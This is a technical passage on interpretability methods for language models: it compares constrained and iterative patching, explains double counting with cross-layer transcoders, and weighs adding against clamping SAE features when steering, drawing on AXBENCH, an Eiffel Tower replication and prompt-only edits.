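Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 1 to layer 2's MLP output and 0.5 to layer 3's. Any change in layer 2's output also causes the model's own layer 3 to change its output by k times as much. The outcome is the sum of the changes in the two outputs. Clamping an output here means setting it to its unedited value plus the feature's write to that output.

| Edit | Total change | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = −0.6 |
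|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add at both layers | 1 + (k + 0.5) = 1.5 + k | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Clamp both outputs | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Add at layer 2 only | 1 + k | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

When k is 0, layer 3 does not depend on layer 2. Its 0.5 must come from elsewhere, for example from the same earlier information that the feature is computed from. Adding at both layers is then correct and agrees with clamping, while adding at layer 2 alone leaves out the 0.5.

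When k is 0.5, everything written to layer 3 is a response to layer 2. Adding at layer 2 alone produces that response and gives the same result as clamping, while adding at both layers produces the response twice.

Double counting can make an effect look too small as well as too large. When k is −0.6, layer 3 opposes layer 2, so if the transcoder learned a write of +0.5 at layer 3, some other input must contribute 1.1 there. Adding at both layers then applies the opposition twice, once as part of the 0.5 and once through layer 3's live response.

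Adding at both layers matches clamping both outputs only when k is 0. Adding at layer 2 alone matches clamping only when k equals the write to layer 3. The two additive edits differ by 0.5 for every value of k.

At any single site, clamping is still the same as adding the right amount. The edit at layer 2 has already moved layer 3's output by k, so clamping that output adds 0.5 − k. A researcher could add that amount directly, but would first have to measure k.

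The error can grow over more layers. Suppose the feature writes 1 to layer 2, and each of the next three layers responds with half of the total change so far. The responses are 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125, which bring the total change to 3.375. A transcoder that reconstructs these outputs perfectly would learn all four numbers as the feature's writes. If a researcher adds all four during a run while the layers still respond, the total is a third too large after layer 3, two thirds too large after layer 4, and 6.75, double the correct value, after layer 5.

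Chains like this seem to occur. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The separate transcoders showed a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. Such chains may occur because the residual stream vector gets longer from layer to layer. Normalization then shrinks what earlier layers wrote, so the model has to keep amplifying a property to keep it readable. A cross-layer feature's decoder vectors already include all of this amplification, so adding them at every layer would repeat it.

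Double counting can also happen without cross-layer features. Adding one steering vector at several layers, or several single-layer features for the same property, causes it if the later layers would have strengthened that property anyway.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting by computing the edited MLP outputs before the edited run and then clamping to them. They call this constrained patching. For one feature, the procedure is:

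1. Run the model without an edit. Record the feature's activation a, the attention patterns, and the MLP output m(ℓ) at every layer ℓ.
2. Choose a factor M for the feature's activation and a range of layers to edit.
3. For each layer in the range, compute m(ℓ) + (M − 1)a d(ℓ), where d(ℓ) is the feature's decoder vector for that layer.
4. Run the model again with the recorded attention patterns, and clamp the MLP outputs in the range to the values from step 3.
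5. After the last layer of the range, let the MLPs compute as usual, and compare later features and the logits with the unedited run.

Suppose the feature in the two-layer example has an activation of 2, and the unedited outputs of layers 2 and 3 are 10 and 4. With M = −1, the activation changes by −4, so the clamped outputs are 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 − 2 = 2. Now suppose k is 0.5 and the researcher instead adds −4 and −2 to the two layers' outputs during the run. The output of layer 3 would fall by 2 in response to the change in layer 2 and by another 2 from the edit, leaving it at 0.

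The edit keeps the transcoder's reconstruction error because it starts from the model's own MLP output and changes only the feature's contribution. To edit several features together, the researcher adds up their changes before clamping. Ameisen and colleagues usually edit groups of features, such as the three active on "Digital" in the acronym prompt, each of which responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Features in a group can write to different layers, which is another reason to edit a range of layers.

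### What constrained patching leaves out

Clamping the MLP outputs also overwrites knock-on effects within the range. If a feature in layer 1 changes a feature in layer 3, and the range runs to layer 5, the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 can't respond to that change.

A researcher therefore has to choose where the range ends, and sometimes no choice captures the whole effect. Suppose feature A writes 1 to layer 2 and 0.5 to layer 4. Its write to layer 2 also activates feature B, which adds 2 to the output of layer 3. Layer 4 does not otherwise respond to the changes in layers 2 and 3. A's full effect is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5.

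| Last layer of the range | Change in layer 2 | Change in layer 3 | Change in layer 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Ending the range early misses what A writes later, but ending it late removes B's contribution. Extending the range to the end of the model would clamp every remaining MLP, so the experiment would no longer test how the model responds.

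For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues edited each group of features over a range of layers, choosing the last layer of the range to suppress the answer's logit most. This is a reasonable way to test whether a group can affect the answer at all, but taking the largest of several results inflates the estimate, as it does when choosing steering coefficients. It also makes the groups hard to compare, since each may have a different range. Reporting the effect for every possible last layer would avoid both problems.

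A less obvious cost is that constrained patching is almost certain to confirm some of the predictions it is supposed to test. Those predictions come from an attribution graph, a diagram that Ameisen and colleagues compute for each prompt. It connects the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens. An edge from feature A to feature B gives A's direct contribution to B's pre-activation, the value that B's encoder computes before its threshold. Leaving aside what attention heads carry between tokens,

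edge = A's activation × sum over the layers in between of d(ℓ)·e

where d(ℓ) is A's decoder vector for layer ℓ and e is B's encoder vector. If A's activation is 2 and the dot products sum to 1.5, the edge is 3.

Setting A to zero subtracts those same decoder vectors from the model's MLP outputs, and B's encoder then reads the result. B's pre-activation falls by 3 because both calculations use the same numbers. Ameisen and colleagues say that the two calculations almost have to agree when attention patterns are frozen, and must agree when the range ends at the layer where B reads. If, according to the graph, A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely, then suppressing A tests only what happens to C and to the word.

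### Iterative patching

Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which lets features inside the range respond to the edit. After editing A, the researcher recomputes every feature that reads from the next layer, uses the new values to compute that layer's output, and repeats this layer by layer to the end of the range. The researcher then puts the resulting residual stream vector back into the original model. In the example with A and B, this gives the full effect of 3.5 if the transcoder describes B correctly.

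The drawback is that errors compound, because each layer's output depends on features that the encoder computed from an already imperfect vector. If each layer enlarged the change by 10 percent, it would be about 2.6 times the correct size after ten layers. Mismatches grew from layer to layer in the tests of the replacement model, which suggests that this is a real risk.

Iterative patching also gives weaker evidence about the model itself. Inside the range, it computes knock-on effects using the transcoder, which also produced the graph. If the transcoder wrongly connects A to B, iterative patching will show B changing. Constrained patching leaves that effect out, and Ameisen and colleagues prefer it for checking graphs because the edit is more precise.

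Editing an SAE feature at a single layer avoids double counting and lets every later layer change in response. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this in Geneformer, an 18-layer model of gene activity in cells. He ablated 120 features one at a time and measured how the SAE features in all later layers changed across 200 cells. Ablating a feature in the first layer still changed an average of 58 features in the last layer by more than his threshold. These are total effects, so a link from the first layer to the last may pass through any layer in between, whereas an edge in an attribution graph leaves out paths that run through other features.

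### The acronym prompt

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for each word in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the features for saying that word's initial letter weakened. By their reasoning, this result was nearly certain because the graph has direct edges between those groups. The effects on the features for saying "DA" and on the logit for "DAG" are better evidence because they depend on steps the edit does not force.

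The team also used this prompt to study the choice of the last layer. They started the range at layer 1, tried end layers throughout the model, and edited each "Analytics" feature with a large factor. According to the graph, these features raise the logit for "DAG" mostly through other features, which promote "A" as the second letter, "DA" and "DAG". Those other features are in layer 13 and later.

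Based on the graph, the effect should therefore level off while the range ends before layer 13, then shrink as the end approaches the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the decrease to the constraint, because once the range covers the intermediate features, they can no longer change and only the direct part of the effect remains. A weak effect when the range ends late therefore does not mean that the "Analytics" features are unimportant. Comparing early and late endings shows how much of the effect depends on MLPs that respond in between.

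An edit can also test whether two paths are separate. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 percent confidence. In the graph, one path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts from Michael Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group. If one group had worked mainly through the other, suppressing it should have weakened the other group as well as the logit.

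### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also has parallel paths. On the path that computes the final digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, using features for numbers near 30 and near 59. Together, the paths produce 95.

A general feature for "the sum is 5" needs input from earlier lookup features, which recognise particular combinations of numbers. A feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs, so if its inputs were the individual numbers, it could not respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

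Reversing the features for a final digit of 6 or 9 changed the answer to 98 or 91. It suppressed the whole final-digit path: the lookup feature, the feature for sums ending in 5 and the feature for sums ending in 95. The path for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact, which fits with both answers still starting with 9.

In the opposite experiment, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the approximate size of each number. This weakened the later features for the size of the sum but did not affect the final-digit path. Together, the two experiments support the claim that the model computes the final digit and the size separately. They do not establish exactly how it combines them, as the unexplained 91 shows.

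Later in the computation, reversing the lookup features for 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, while reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely. This fits the graph, in which a less precise estimate of the sum stays active when the final-digit information is gone.

### The correlation between graph influence and ablation

The acronym and addition experiments tested a few hand-picked groups. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the results with a measure of influence. To compute influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one feature on another is the sum over all paths between them. If A supplies half of B's input, B supplies 0.4 of C's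 input, and A supplies another 0.1 directly, A's influence on C is

0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3

They used constrained patching from the layer where each feature reads to two layers later. They measured the size of the change in every later feature as a fraction of its original activation. The Spearman correlation between influence and this change was 0.72. This measure compares rankings, so it would be 1 if pairs of features with more influence always showed larger changes.

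The result is good evidence that influence identifies the pairs worth testing, but weaker evidence that the graph correctly describes how the features interact. Influence doesn't include sign, so a feature shown in the graph as exciting another could inhibit it without lowering the correlation. Some of the pairs are also connected by a direct edge, and constrained patching is almost certain to confirm those edges. Computing the correlation only for pairs without a direct edge would be a stricter test.

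The choice of range, which Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary, could also have lowered the correlation. Influence includes what a feature writes to all later layers, but the edit stops after two layers.

Their test on the model's output provides some evidence about indirect paths. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature and measured the KL divergence from the unedited prediction. A feature's influence, which includes indirect paths, predicted this divergence better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. If the indirect paths in the graph were mostly wrong, including them should not have improved the prediction.

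### The choices in circuit-tracer

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library that researchers outside Anthropic can use to run these experiments on open models of up to 14 billion parameters. An intervention specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and the feature's new activation, so it clamps the feature instead of adding to it. The library then returns the new logits and feature activations.

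By default, circuit-tracer uses iterative patching, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching in their main experiments. If a researcher keeps the default and gets a different result from theirs, the difference may be due to the patching method rather than the model. The library also offers constrained patching over a chosen range of layers and direct-effects patching.

In one case study, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the activations of features for Texas by −4 and set features for California, which they had found on a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original activations. They constrained the edit to layers 16 to 21, which was late enough for all the edited features to have an effect. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at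 0.303.

The changed answer shows that features for a state can determine which capital the model names, but not how much the Texas features contributed to the original answer, because the team suppressed them and introduced California features in the same run. Running the two edits separately would show the Texas features' contribution, and repeating them with iterative patching would show how much the result depends on the method.

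Hanna and colleagues say that the attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, but they do not specify whether the case study's interventions froze them too. This affects how to interpret a failed prediction. If attention was free to change, the graph may have described the MLPs correctly, and the prediction may have failed only because a head attended to a different token. Running the intervention once with attention frozen and once with it free would distinguish this from an error in how the graph described the MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has since added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention, which could help when the two runs give different results.

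The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but the package comes from a different code repository from the one in the paper. Anyone installing the library should therefore check which version they have, and anyone publishing an experiment should report the version, the patching method, the range of layers and the attention setting.

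### Replications and criticism

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the early replications in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by researchers from five organisations. The implementations included circuit-tracer and separate ones by EleutherAI and Goodfire. They reproduced many of the original findings, though mostly in smaller models with simpler behaviour. Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas question included the expected path through Texas, but also shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Editing the Texas features would leave those shortcuts in place.

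Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tested the method on a task that researchers already understood fairly well. GPT-2 Small is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and has to continue with a number above 11. Some of the cross-layer transcoder's features were sensible, including one that is active only for years ending near 11 and promotes larger numbers. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Lindsey and colleagues note that these results differ somewhat from the earlier account of the mechanism, partly because many of the features respond to a narrow set of inputs.

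There is a similar question about how models add numbers. Other research suggests that they represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show lookup tables instead. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up such geometric structures. The edits to 36 + 59 do not settle which description is right, because a lookup feature might correspond to a small part of the helix, and suppressing it could then change the answer in either case.

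A more direct criticism is that the cross-layer transcoder can skip steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the product of a one-week research sprint, found this in a toy model. It also gives preliminary evidence that in real language models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their Copenhagen example. With single-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph omits these interactions, so if they also occur in the original model, the graph is wrong about the mechanism.

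Constrained patching can miss this kind of error. In the two-layer example, clamping both outputs gives 1.5 whether layer 3 responds to layer 2 (k = 0.5) or computes its 0.5 independently (k = 0), although only the first case has an intermediate step. Ending the clamped range at layer 2 would distinguish the two cases, because layer 3 could then respond. The total change would be 1.5 if layer 3 depends on layer 2 and 1 if it does not.

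## Editing every token while the model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When a researcher edits a feature at every token, the earlier edits can therefore change the activations that later edits act on. If an edit has made the model mention a bridge, a bridge feature may already be active at the next token before the researcher edits it. Addition adds its vector to that existing activation, whereas clamping sets the feature to the same value at every token.

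### How an edit reaches later tokens

If a researcher edits the output of layer 15 at every token, each edit reaches later tokens through attention in layer 16 and above. It can also change which token the model writes, and that token then enters the network at the first layer.

When a researcher edits a single layer, such as layer 15, the effect can accumulate at that layer only through the text the model writes. At later tokens, attention heads up to layer 15 read the outputs of layers below the edit, which the edit has not changed. So if the text stays the same, the activation that arrives at layer 15 is identical to the one in the unedited run, and adding 4 gives the baseline plus 4 at every token, however long the text is.

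When several layers are edited, an edit at one token can also affect the edited layers at later tokens through attention. For example, an edit to layer 11 at token 5 can change what arrives at layer 15 at token 6, even if the text is the same.

Key-value caching can also change the experiment when the code edits only the newest token at each step. Most programs store the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them. Later tokens then still read the edited versions of earlier ones. Without the cache, the program recomputes the earlier tokens without their edits at every step, so only the newest edit remains.

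### A four-token example

Suppose a feature is inactive throughout the unedited run, and half of its activation at one position carries over to the next through the text the model writes. A researcher either adds 4 to the feature's activation at each position or clamps it to 4.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation when adding 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
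| Activation when clamping to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Amount that the clamp adds | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With addition, each activation is 4 plus half of the previous one, so the activation approaches 8. In general, if a fraction r carries over and r is between −1 and 1, adding α each time leads to

α / (1 − r)

The same setting therefore produces edits of different sizes. To match the clamp after the first position, the researcher would have to add 2 instead of 4. If everything carried over (r = 1), adding 4 would give 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the activation would keep growing until a nonlinearity stopped it.

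The text can also lower the value, for example if the model writes that it is not really a bridge. With r = −0.5, adding 4 at every position gives values of 4, 2, 3 and 2.5, while a clamp has to add 6 at every position after the first to hold the value at 4. The clamp can add more than 4 here because the component along a direction can be negative. An SAE feature's coefficient is never negative before the edit, so clamping it to 4 adds at most 4.

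In a real model, the fraction that carries over will depend on the prompt and on the words the model writes. A clamp adjusts for this fraction automatically, but the size of the edit varies from token to token.

### Adding and clamping on AXBENCH

Wu and colleagues compared the two edits on instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they edited the SAE feature whose label described it while the model answered ten ordinary instructions, using up to 128 tokens per answer. They used five instructions to choose among 14 strengths and the other five to evaluate the chosen strength. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any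 rating is zero.

| Edit | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.093 |
| Minimum clamping | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Adding did better than clamping at every layer, though its advantage was much smaller in the larger model. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, clamping won 49.2 percent of the comparisons with adding, counting ties as half a win. The paper lists clamping's mean score as 0.088, but the four clamping scores average 0.093.

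These scores are all very low for a scale that goes up to 2. The lowest harmonic mean above zero is 1, when all three ratings are 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83 percent of the answers scored zero. The ranking of the edits therefore depends on the small minority of answers that scored above zero.

It is also odd that clamping did so much worse. Both edits used multiples of the feature's maximum activation, and they are identical on any token where the feature is inactive. Clamping adds less once the text has activated the feature, but a higher target from the search over strengths could have made up for that.

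The clamping formula is one possible explanation. As printed, it omits the encoder's bias and nonlinearity, so even a small factor can add a large vector when an inactive feature has a strongly negative dot product with the encoder vector. This would fit another result that Wu and colleagues call odd, in which small clamping factors affected the answers much as large ones did, adding more of the concept and making the answers less relevant. However, the printed formula may simplify what their code does. Repeating the comparison with the full encoder would test this explanation.

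Minimum clamping, which never lowers a feature, scored similarly to ordinary clamping. This is only weak evidence that lowering features that are already high does no harm, because 12 of the 14 clamping factors set the target above the feature's recorded maximum, where the two kinds of clamp rarely differ.

### The Eiffel Tower experiment

The results of a 2025 attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration on an open model favoured clamping. The attempt used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a hand-picked SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of 32. The first test varied the strength of an additive edit over 50 prompts, with up to 256 tokens per answer. Weak edits had no visible effect. The tower began to appear when the edit's strength reached about half the typical length of the activation vector, or about twice the feature's recorded maximum of 4.77. Fluency and relevance fell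 abruptly over the same range. Stronger edits produced strings of repeated tokens and lowered the concept rating.

The useful range was narrow and differed between prompts. Asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and wrote gibberish at strength 11. Asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11. This pattern could arise because the prompts differ in how much the text already written affects what the model writes next, or in how unlikely the topic is to begin with.

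At the best additive strength, answers of up to 512 tokens to 400 prompts averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the unedited model when instructed to mention the tower. Clamping the feature at the strength chosen for addition raised the concept rating and the share of answers containing "Eiffel" without reducing fluency or relevance.

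Editing eight Eiffel Tower features in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23 gave only a marginally better overall score than editing one. An automated search chose the strengths. Fluency and relevance improved, but the concept rating fell slightly. The features may be redundant, or the search may have missed the best strengths because the ratings were noisy. The strengths also depend on each other, since an edit in layer 11 changes the input to the later edited layers.

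### Why the two results disagree

The two experiments differed in much more than the edit.

| | AXBENCH | Eiffel Tower experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Concepts | 500 per layer | 1 |
| Choice of feature | by automatic label | by hand |
| Strength for clamping | chosen separately | reused from addition |
| Longest answer | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS |

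Noise is the explanation with the most direct evidence. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* repeated AXBENCH's random split of the instructions ten times for one kind of trained steering vector. The average score over the concepts ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, with a standard deviation of 0.021. If scores for SAE features vary by a similar amount, noise could account for the 0.020 gap between adding and clamping at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, but not easily for the gaps of 0.114 and 0.090 in Gemma-2-2B.

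Wu and colleagues tested whether the source of the maximum activation affected the score. When they took it from their own evaluation data instead of Neuronpedia's records, the score for adding fell only from 0.165 to 0.152.

The choice of feature matters much more than the choice between adding and clamping. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* quotes a score of 0.546 for SAE steering at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, from work that recommends choosing features with a strong effect on the output. The corresponding AXBENCH score for adding is 0.191. This difference is several times the gap between adding and clamping at that layer, so a hand-picked feature could easily behave differently from the average of 500 automatically labelled ones. The quoted score does not show whether adding or clamping works better with well-chosen features.

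In the Llama experiment, clamping did better than addition even though it reused a strength chosen to suit addition, so the choice of strength probably doesn't explain the result. A separate search might have found an even better setting for clamping. How the model, concept and answer length affect the comparison is still a guess, because neither experiment varied them one at a time while comparing the edits. Answer length is worth testing because the text has more time to raise or lower the feature in a longer answer.

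The experimenter suggested that clamping might help by preventing excessive activations or by counteracting features that suppress the tower. Which explanation is possible depends on what the clamp held fixed. If it set the SAE coefficient, it could never add more than the additive edit at the same strength, so any benefit must have come from adding less on some tokens. If it set the component along the decoder vector, it could also have added more than the additive edit wherever that component was negative. In either case, a clamp at layer 15 could not undo suppression in later layers. Recording how much each edit added at every token would help distinguish the two explanations.

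With trained steering vectors, the choice of edit seems to matter less. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports "no essential difference" between adding and clamping in experiments that trained the strength and direction together. The training answers already expressed the concept, so training could adapt the strength to the kind of text the edited model would later produce. A researcher who takes a vector from an SAE and picks a strength afterwards does not have this advantage. The paper recommends adding because it is simpler and takes less computation, though the difference in computation hardly matters here. It estimates that clamping takes four times as much arithmetic per token as adding, but still only about 0.0001 percent of the computation in Llama-2-7B.

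### One-sided clamps and changing strengths

A one-sided clamp sets a limit and edits only the tokens that violate it. Suppose a feature would take the values 0, 1, 6 and 2 at four positions, with the 6 coming from a token that names the bridge. Leaving aside any carry-over between positions, the edits give:

| Edit | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
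| Add 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Clamp to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Floor of 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Ceiling of 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A floor, also called minimum clamping, keeps the feature active while preserving its stronger response to the bridge's name. It adds nothing once the text alone keeps the feature above the limit. A ceiling removes only the activity above its limit, so it suits tests of whether unusually high activity causes a behaviour, provided the researcher reports how many tokens exceeded the limit.

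RePS uses a one-sided clamp to suppress concepts during training, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* explains that the method switches to addition when it steers the finished model. RePS's benchmark scores therefore measure an additive edit and are not good evidence for one-sided clamps.

Another compromise is to add less as the answer continues. In the four-token example, adding 4, 2, 2 and 2 would match the clamp exactly. Halving the amount each time, to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, would give activations of 4, 4, 3 and 2. A fixed schedule works well only if the researcher knows how much carries over, whereas clamping measures the feature at every token. A decaying schedule also makes it hard to interpret an effect that fades late in the answer, because the edit has faded too. The strength can instead depend on the current activation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* mentions a method that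 sets the strength separately for each token, which requires a dot product and a comparison.

### Editing only the prompt

A researcher can also edit activations only at the prompt tokens. These edits still affect later layers at the generated tokens through attention, but the researcher makes no further edits as the answer gets longer.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trained additive steering vectors for different sets of tokens and tested them on ten concepts per model, with three random seeds. The prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens. The table gives the best overall score and the best concept rating from a search over training settings, and the two may come from different settings.

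| Edited tokens | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and answer tokens | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

Editing the whole prompt gave the highest concept ratings in all three models, so a model does not need an edit at each new token to keep writing about a concept. Editing four tokens gave the best overall scores, and editing eight was no better. Since these are the best results from a search, they probably overstate how well the edits would work on a new concept. But the four-token edit still did better on larger sets of concepts, with settings chosen on three development concepts: 0.758 against 0.736 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.859 against 0.821 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.049 against 0.919 in Qwen2.5-32B.

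These comparisons do not show how much of an every-token edit's effect comes from editing the prompt. Each set of tokens had its own trained vector, and the paper found that the best directions for prompt-only and every-token editing differ. To measure the effect of editing the prompt, a researcher would have to train one vector and compare the results of applying it at every token with the results of switching it off when the answer begins.

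Editing every token reduced arithmetic accuracy much more than the four-token edit did. On a short version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, unedited Gemma-2-9B answered 93.0 percent correctly. Its accuracy fell to 68.4 percent with the four-token edit and 8.6 percent with the edit to every token. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 97.0, 78.2 and 6.6 percent. One plausible reason is that each step in a worked solution depends on earlier steps, so editing every token creates many chances for errors that affect later steps. Some loss is unavoidable when the model also has to write about an unrelated concept, since asking for the concept in the prompt lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy to 88.6 percent.

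Prompt-only edits also have a weakness. The mathematics prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, so the four edited tokens were a tiny part of what the model read. The four-token edit had a lower overall steering score than the every-token edit in the two Gemma models (0.36 against 0.66 and 0.49 against 0.64), but a higher one in Qwen2.5-32B (1.04 against 0.75). The every-token edit was also better at resisting instructions to avoid the concept. Reducing its strength to 80 or 50 percent did not remove the trade-off between resisting these instructions and preserving accuracy, so excessive strength does not fully explain the loss of accuracy.

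### Steering scores and a feature's causal role

A high steering score shows that an edit can make a model write about a concept without ruining the answer. It is much weaker evidence that the model uses the edited feature when it writes about that concept without the edit. For example, training for prompt-only editing and training for every-token editing produce different directions, yet both directions steer the same model towards the same concept at the same layer. A high score can't show which of them, if either, the model normally uses.

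A low score is equally hard to interpret. An edit that reliably makes the model mention the Eiffel Tower, but in broken sentences, has a clear causal effect, yet it scores zero if the judge gives it no points for fluency. Better detection of a concept also doesn't guarantee better steering towards it. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

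In long answers, the effect also comes partly from the text the model has already written. Once the edited model has written "Eiffel Tower", an unedited model given the same text would probably stay on the subject. A judge who rates the whole answer therefore can't tell how much of the later text depends on editing those tokens too.

The researcher can separate these influences by saving an unedited answer and a steered one, then feeding each text to the model with the edit on and off. Suppose the outcome is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "London" at a late token, measured as a change from the unedited run on the unedited text:

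| | Unedited answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit off | 0 | 5 |
| Edit on | 1 | 6 |

In this invented example, the edit adds 1 on either text, and the change of text adds 5. The edit caused the whole effect of 6, since it also produced the new text. But at this token, 5 of the 6 comes from the model reading words it has already written, and any other edit that produced the same words would also have added that 5.

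## Checking whether the edited state is one the model uses

An edit can change the output by putting the network in a state that no input produces. Suppose two activations are always equal in unedited runs, for example both 2 on one prompt and both 5 on another, and a later unit computes their difference, which is always 0. On the first prompt, adding 3 to the first activation or clamping it to 5 changes the pair to (5, 2), and the later unit outputs 3. Although 5 is a normal value for the first activation, this combination never occurs in unedited runs, so any effect that passes through the later unit uses a pathway that is normally inactive.

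If an edit changes the output, the activation can influence it, but the model may not use the activation that way on its own. To test this, a researcher can compare the size of the edit with how much the activation naturally differs between prompts, and try edits of the same size in other directions. A better test is to check whether later layers treat the edited value as the property it is supposed to represent.

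### Writing a state that later layers use

Checking how later layers use a value requires a task in which the value has known consequences. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on such a task. The prompt lists a series of moves, and the model writes all three bits of the state after each one. Two "visible" bits depend only on which moves have occurred. The third, "hidden" bit also depends on their order, so the model has to track the sequence. The task has two versions, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8, which update the hidden bit by different rules.

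Shih and colleagues edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the current hidden bit appears, and left the text unchanged. They computed the average activation for each state and used the difference between two states with opposite hidden bits, keeping only the part in a 16-dimensional subspace:

h becomes h + P(μ(flipped state) − μ(current state))

Here μ is the average activation for a state, and P projects onto the subspace. The edit changes the state by adding to the activation. Suppose the component along some direction averages 2 when the bit is 0 and 8 when it is 1. To flip the bit, the edit adds 6 if it is 0 and subtracts 6 if it is 1. A component of 2.5 therefore becomes 8.5 rather than the average of 8.

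If later layers use the edited value as the hidden bit, the model should apply the next move to the flipped bit. The test included only items on which the flipped and original states lead to different next bits. The model applied the move to the flipped bit on 80 percent of these items in Q8 and 91 percent in D8, compared with about 2 percent after edits in random or perpendicular subspaces of the same rank.

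An edit that only pushed the model towards writing a 1 could also get some of these items right. The move-swap test keeps the edited state and changes the next move. Suppose one move preserves the bit and another reverses it. If the model uses an edited bit of 1, it should write 1 after the first move and 0 after the second, whereas a push towards 1 would produce 1 both times. In Q8, the model wrote the bit that fitted the actual move 57 percentage points more often than the bit that fitted the alternative move. In D8, the difference was 68 points.

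A patched activation might also contain an answer the model had already prepared in the other run. To test this, Shih and colleagues injected activations from runs in which the next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move on 80 percent of items in Q8 and 90 percent in D8, and followed the other run's continuation on the rest.

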